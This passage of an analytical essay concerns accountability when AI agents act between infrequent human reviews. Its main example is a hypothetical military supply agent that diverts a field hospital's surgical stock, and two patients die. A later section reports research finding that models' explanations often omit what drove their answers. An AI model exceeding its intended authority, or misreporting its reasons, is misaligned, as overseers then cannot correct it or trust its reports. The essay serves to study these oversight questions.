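Agencies sometimes cite a low number of successful appeals as evidence that their decisions are sound. The number is hard to interpret because it depends on who appeals as well as on how many decisions are wrong. Consider two invented agencies:

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 20,000 | 2,000 |
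| Wrong decisions appealed and reversed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct decisions appealed and upheld | 800 | 800 |
| Wrong decisions left standing | 19,000 | 1,000 |

Both agencies would report 1,800 appeals, a success rate of 56%, and reversals in 1% of all decisions, but Agency A would leave nineteen times as many errors uncorrected. If independent reviewers checked a random 300 of the decisions that nobody appealed, they would find about 58 errors at Agency A and three at Agency B. Like the officer's Monday sample, this audit could miss rarer errors if it is too small.

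Agencies should publish these audit results alongside the number of decisions, appeals and reversals, how long each correction took, and how much money they had collected by then. If audits found few errors among people who rarely appeal, and corrections came before anyone had to pay, an agency would have a good case for letting an agent act before a person reviews its decisions. If errors were common in those groups, a person would need to review adverse decisions before they took effect, because more frequent contact with the agent's supervisor wouldn't be enough.

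The figures would also have to show what happened after a reversal. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) asks how one person's successful review would lead to systemic action. An agency could record the reason for each reversal and pause all similar decisions after, for example, three reversals on the same ground. Australia's tribunal rejected income averaging many times, so a rule like this would probably have stopped Robodebt years earlier if officials couldn't override it without telling anyone.

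## Who answers for a decision nobody reviewed

Inquiries into Robodebt traced much of the harm to officials who misled colleagues or disregarded warnings. Responsibility for an AI agent's decision is harder to assign when everyone involved did roughly what their job required.

Suppose that on Wednesday the supply agent moves most of a field hospital's surgical supplies to a battalion on standby, which the agent classifies as "preparing to deploy". The agent raises no question about the move, and no rule forbids moving hospital stock. Casualties arrive on Saturday, and two patients die because the supplies are gone. The officer finds out on Monday. Another depot could have replaced the stock within a day if anyone had noticed. A month earlier, the hospital had complained to the commander's staff about a smaller shipment of the same kind, and the staff had put the complaint on file.

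### The officer and the commander

The officer with the Monday hour is the easiest person to blame, but had little control over what happened on Wednesday. Madeleine Elish (2019) calls people in this position "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision. The officer would deserve blame for giving a bad answer, such as an earlier ruling that all standby battalions count as preparing to deploy, or for ignoring a sign of trouble, but did neither here.

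The commander who set the weekly interval had more control. The law of war holds superiors responsible for crimes they didn't order but failed to prevent or punish. The Cove's article cites Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions as the treaty basis for this command responsibility. These articles bind Britain and Australia but not the United States. A superior is responsible if they knew of a subordinate's breach, or had information that should have led them to that conclusion at the time, and failed to take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it. Commanders who learn of breaches must also report them and, where appropriate, start disciplinary or criminal proceedings.

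Courts have differed on how much a commander must do to find out about crimes by subordinates. In 2001, in a case about the Čelebići prison camp, appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal ruled that a commander isn't guilty merely for failing to seek information. But they accepted that a general warning can be enough, such as knowing that soldiers had been drinking before a mission. The International Criminal Court's statute uses the stricter words "should have known". In 2009, judges in the case of the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba took this to mean that commanders must actively find out what their troops are doing.

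Under the Čelebići ruling, a weekly channel could protect the commander, because fewer reports mean fewer warnings. The stricter standard removes much of that protection. The hospital's complaint would probably count as a warning under both, if it reached the commander as well as the staff.

The doctrine doesn't fit the supply agent directly, however. It covers crimes by people under someone's command, and an agent can't form the intent that most crimes require. A mistaken shipment isn't a war crime either. A prosecutor would more likely charge the commander with neglecting their own duty. US military law, for example, punishes dereliction of duty through neglect, even when nobody is harmed.

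The duty to punish has no obvious equivalent, since nobody can punish software. The closest match would be to suspend the agent's authority over hospital stock on Monday, look for similar shipments, and tell every affected hospital.

### Whether a long interval can be the culpable act

A commander can be culpable for how long an agent goes unchecked, depending on what the agent is allowed to do. Leaving an agent alone for a week to distribute socks is not wrong. Here, however, the commander left it free to take supplies that a hospital might need within hours and arranged for nobody to check for up to seven days, when assigning a duty officer or adding a one-line prohibition would have been easy.

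The reason a commander was out of contact also matters. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeal judges acquitted Bemba, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulties a remote commander faces with troops in a foreign country. A commander whose link to an agent is jammed could argue something similar, but the argument would be weak for someone who had chosen to be out of contact.

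A defence lawyer would also ask whether more frequent contact would have saved the patients. If the officer had met the agent daily and read a random 30 of each day's 200 records, he or she would have had a 15% chance of seeing the hospital shipment on Thursday. The officer would almost certainly have seen it on a separate list of all shipments from hospital stock, which normally number about two a day. The strongest charge is therefore that the commander allowed such shipments without an alert, a prohibition or anyone on call. The long interval made that failure worse but wasn't its only cause.

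### The approving official, the developer and the state

The official who approved deployment should have known what the agent could do and how it had performed in tests. The official would be negligent if they approved it without asking what happens to hospital stock when the priority rule conflicts with a hospital's needs.

American rules give a court little help in judging such an official. NSPM-11, the June memorandum on AI in national security, makes commanders and heads of agencies accountable for "these obligations". In the White House's text, that phrase follows rules on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, so it doesn't clearly cover a misdirected shipment. The memorandum also replaced a Biden-era framework of minimum risk-management practices without supplying its own, as EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing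 Guardrails on AI* (2026). An investigator could have measured the official's conduct against such practices.

The developer made the model that misread the order, but may have had no part in its use. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon and cloud providers test each new version of Anthropic's Claude before approving it. Once the model is in use, Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts or change the model. A developer in that position can prevent harm mainly before delivery, through training, testing and honest warnings about what the model does badly.

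American law already protects some military suppliers from liability for design defects. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a contractor is protected if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. The case concerned a helicopter's escape hatch. It is unclear how a court would apply the ruling to a language model, because nobody can specify a model's behaviour as precisely as a hatch.

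The state is the simplest party to hold responsible. Under international law it answers to other states for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. It could also compensate the patients' families without proving that any individual was at fault. But if only the state pays, the people who set the system's permissions and the interval between human contacts may have little reason to choose more carefully next time.

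### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that sometimes none of these candidates can be blamed. Andreas Matthias gave the problem its name in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that people are responsible for a machine only if they know enough about its behaviour to control it. When a machine learns from experience, its makers and operators can't fully predict what it will do, so he concludes that holding them responsible would be unjust. Society must then either stop using such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

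Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose wrong targets, and they can't foresee its choices once it acts autonomously. The commander's orders don't fully determine those choices. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it makes no sense. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for each death, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

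Marcus Schulzke argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that armies already divide responsibility among people who control different parts of an action. Superiors decide what a soldier may do, with what equipment and under which rules, and answer for those decisions even though the soldier acts independently. On this view, the people who deploy a machine are responsible for that decision and for the terms they set.

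This reply works well for the hospital. Anyone who wrote "preparing to deploy" without defining it could have predicted that the agent would sometimes misread it, and that is enough to make them responsible, even though nobody could have predicted that particular shipment.

It doesn't remove the gap entirely. Suppose the ministry had tested the agent on thousands of cases, protected hospital stock and kept a duty officer on call, but a failure that no test had revealed killed a patient. Perhaps nobody would deserve blame, as when a well-built bridge collapses in an unprecedented storm. Sparrow would object that a machine's choice to kill someone is different from a storm, and for a weapon he may be right. For a supply error, most people would probably accept compensation and a better test.

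A more ordinary gap arises when each person assumes that someone else has set the terms. The official may expect the commander to write a default for when nobody responds, while the commander takes approval of the agent to mean that it already has one. A ministry can close that gap by naming who is responsible for each of the seven parts of the delegation before the agent starts.

### A developer that cannot switch the system off

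NSPM-11 further limits what a developer can do after delivery. Section 2(c) directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but may grant exceptions for up to a year. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that under this rule a company can't withdraw a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns about the model's military use.

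The clause moves responsibility towards the government, since it would be unfair to blame a developer for not stopping a system it had no power to stop. But the developer may be the first to learn of a defect, because it sees how similar models behave elsewhere. If it discovers on Thursday that the model misreads priority rules, it can only warn the ministry. Somebody there has to read the warning before Monday and have the authority to suspend the agent.

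### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Many observers see the clause as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in the negotiations but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

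The Pentagon's main argument is about democratic authority. Hegseth said that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives," should decide what the armed forces do. His under secretary, Emil Michael, raised the practical concern that Anthropic might change or disable the model during a war. He cited an executive's questions about Claude's use in a military operation. He also said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. That would make a supplier part of the clarification channel, and a commander might have to wait for its answer. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates.

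Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the military makes operational decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes his claim that the two limits concern only "high-level usage areas". He told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law wasn't written for the amount of surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

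An elected government should decide how its forces fight, but that doesn't oblige a company to sell it a product for every purpose. The Pentagon's case is stronger when few suppliers can do the work, because one company's refusal could effectively set military policy, while Anthropic's is stronger when its limit on use is based on test results the buyer doesn't have. The courts mostly had to decide the narrower question of how far the government may go in excluding a company that refuses.

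On 27 August, the California court ruled largely for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied the company a fair process. It also found that the first of the two laws covers sabotage by an adversary, and that this didn't describe Anthropic. The government had backed away from its claim that the company had backdoor access to deployed models. The court added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

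On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The second law also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training restrictions into Claude fits that description, whatever the company's motive. Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch". The court answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law required deceptive or subversive conduct, and openly enforcing a contract is neither.

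The two rulings can coexist because they interpret different laws. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, which could bring the case before the full appeals court. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

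Neither ruling decides who would answer for harm caused by a deployed model, or who should set the limits on military AI. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, would leave those limits to Congress (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). But the dispute shows how a supplier's objections could matter later. If a developer warns in writing that its model is unreliable for a task, an official who uses it for that task anyway can hardly claim they had no reason to expect failure.

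### The records an inquiry would need

An investigator who arrives on Tuesday, after the deaths have come to light, would need these records:

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Instructions in force on Wednesday, with the author and time of each change | Whether the agent misread a clear order or followed a bad one |
| Questions the agent asked, with the time of each answer | Whether anyone left a relevant doubt unresolved |
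| Permissions the agent used, and who granted them | Whether the shipment was within its authority |
| The reviewer's decisions, and the records the reviewer saw | Whether the officer could have noticed the problem |
| Complaints and developer warnings, with their recipients | What the commander and the approving official had reason to know |
| Model version and test results | Whether the developer or the official should have expected the error |

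Besides keeping these records out of the agent's reach, the ministry should save a copy of the instructions each time someone edits them. Otherwise a well-meaning officer who corrects the priority line could erase the version that caused the harm.

The Cove's article proposes a similar record for strikes that an AI system recommended. The record would include the model, its confidence score and how people verified the target. The article draws on the dispute over Lavender, an Israeli system that journalists said generated lists of people to attack in Gaza. The Israeli military described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and rejected the journalists' figures. The article argues that even if the military's account is accurate, the documentation of human approval wouldn't withstand independent review.

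Investigators could also ask the agent why it made the shipment, but they shouldn't rely on its answer. On Monday it would write a new explanation from whatever remained in its memory, which may be a summary that leaves out the decisive detail. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) found that models given sample questions whose correct answer was always option A often chose A for new questions, then gave plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints in questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using them only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but investigators can't assume so.

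Any reasoning the software recorded on Wednesday is better evidence, as it was in the Hugging Face investigation, though it may also be incomplete. The ministry can test an explanation by running the same model version on the same request 50 times with the battalion listed on standby and 50 times with no deployment planned. If the agent takes the hospital's supplies about equally often in both cases, the battalion's status probably wasn't the reason, even if the agent wrote that it was.

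### What a first case would have to decide

No court is known to have ruled on harm that a military AI agent caused between scheduled human contacts. The most useful legal test would be whether a reasonable commander would have left the agent alone for that long, given what it could do, how soon its mistakes would become irreversible, and what had already gone wrong. That test applies to decisions people made before the agent acted, so it doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the specific action that caused the harm.

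The closest guide may be *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), a British case in which injured soldiers and soldiers' families argued that the ministry had failed to provide suitable equipment and training for operations in Iraq. The Supreme Court allowed the negligence claims to go to trial. The majority held that the legal immunity for decisions in combat doesn't extend to planning and preparation far from the battlefield. A decision made at a desk months earlier about how often humans will contact an AI system looks much more like preparation than combat.

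A similar claim by American soldiers would probably fail, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that service members can't sue the government for injuries related to their service. The first American test might instead be a court-martial for dereliction of duty. If it convicted a commander whose agent had stayed within its permissions, other commanders would have to treat the interval between human contacts and the agent's permissions as their own decisions. If it acquitted the commander because nobody could have predicted the shipment, Matthias's responsibility gap would exist in practice, and Congress would have to decide who answers for such deaths.
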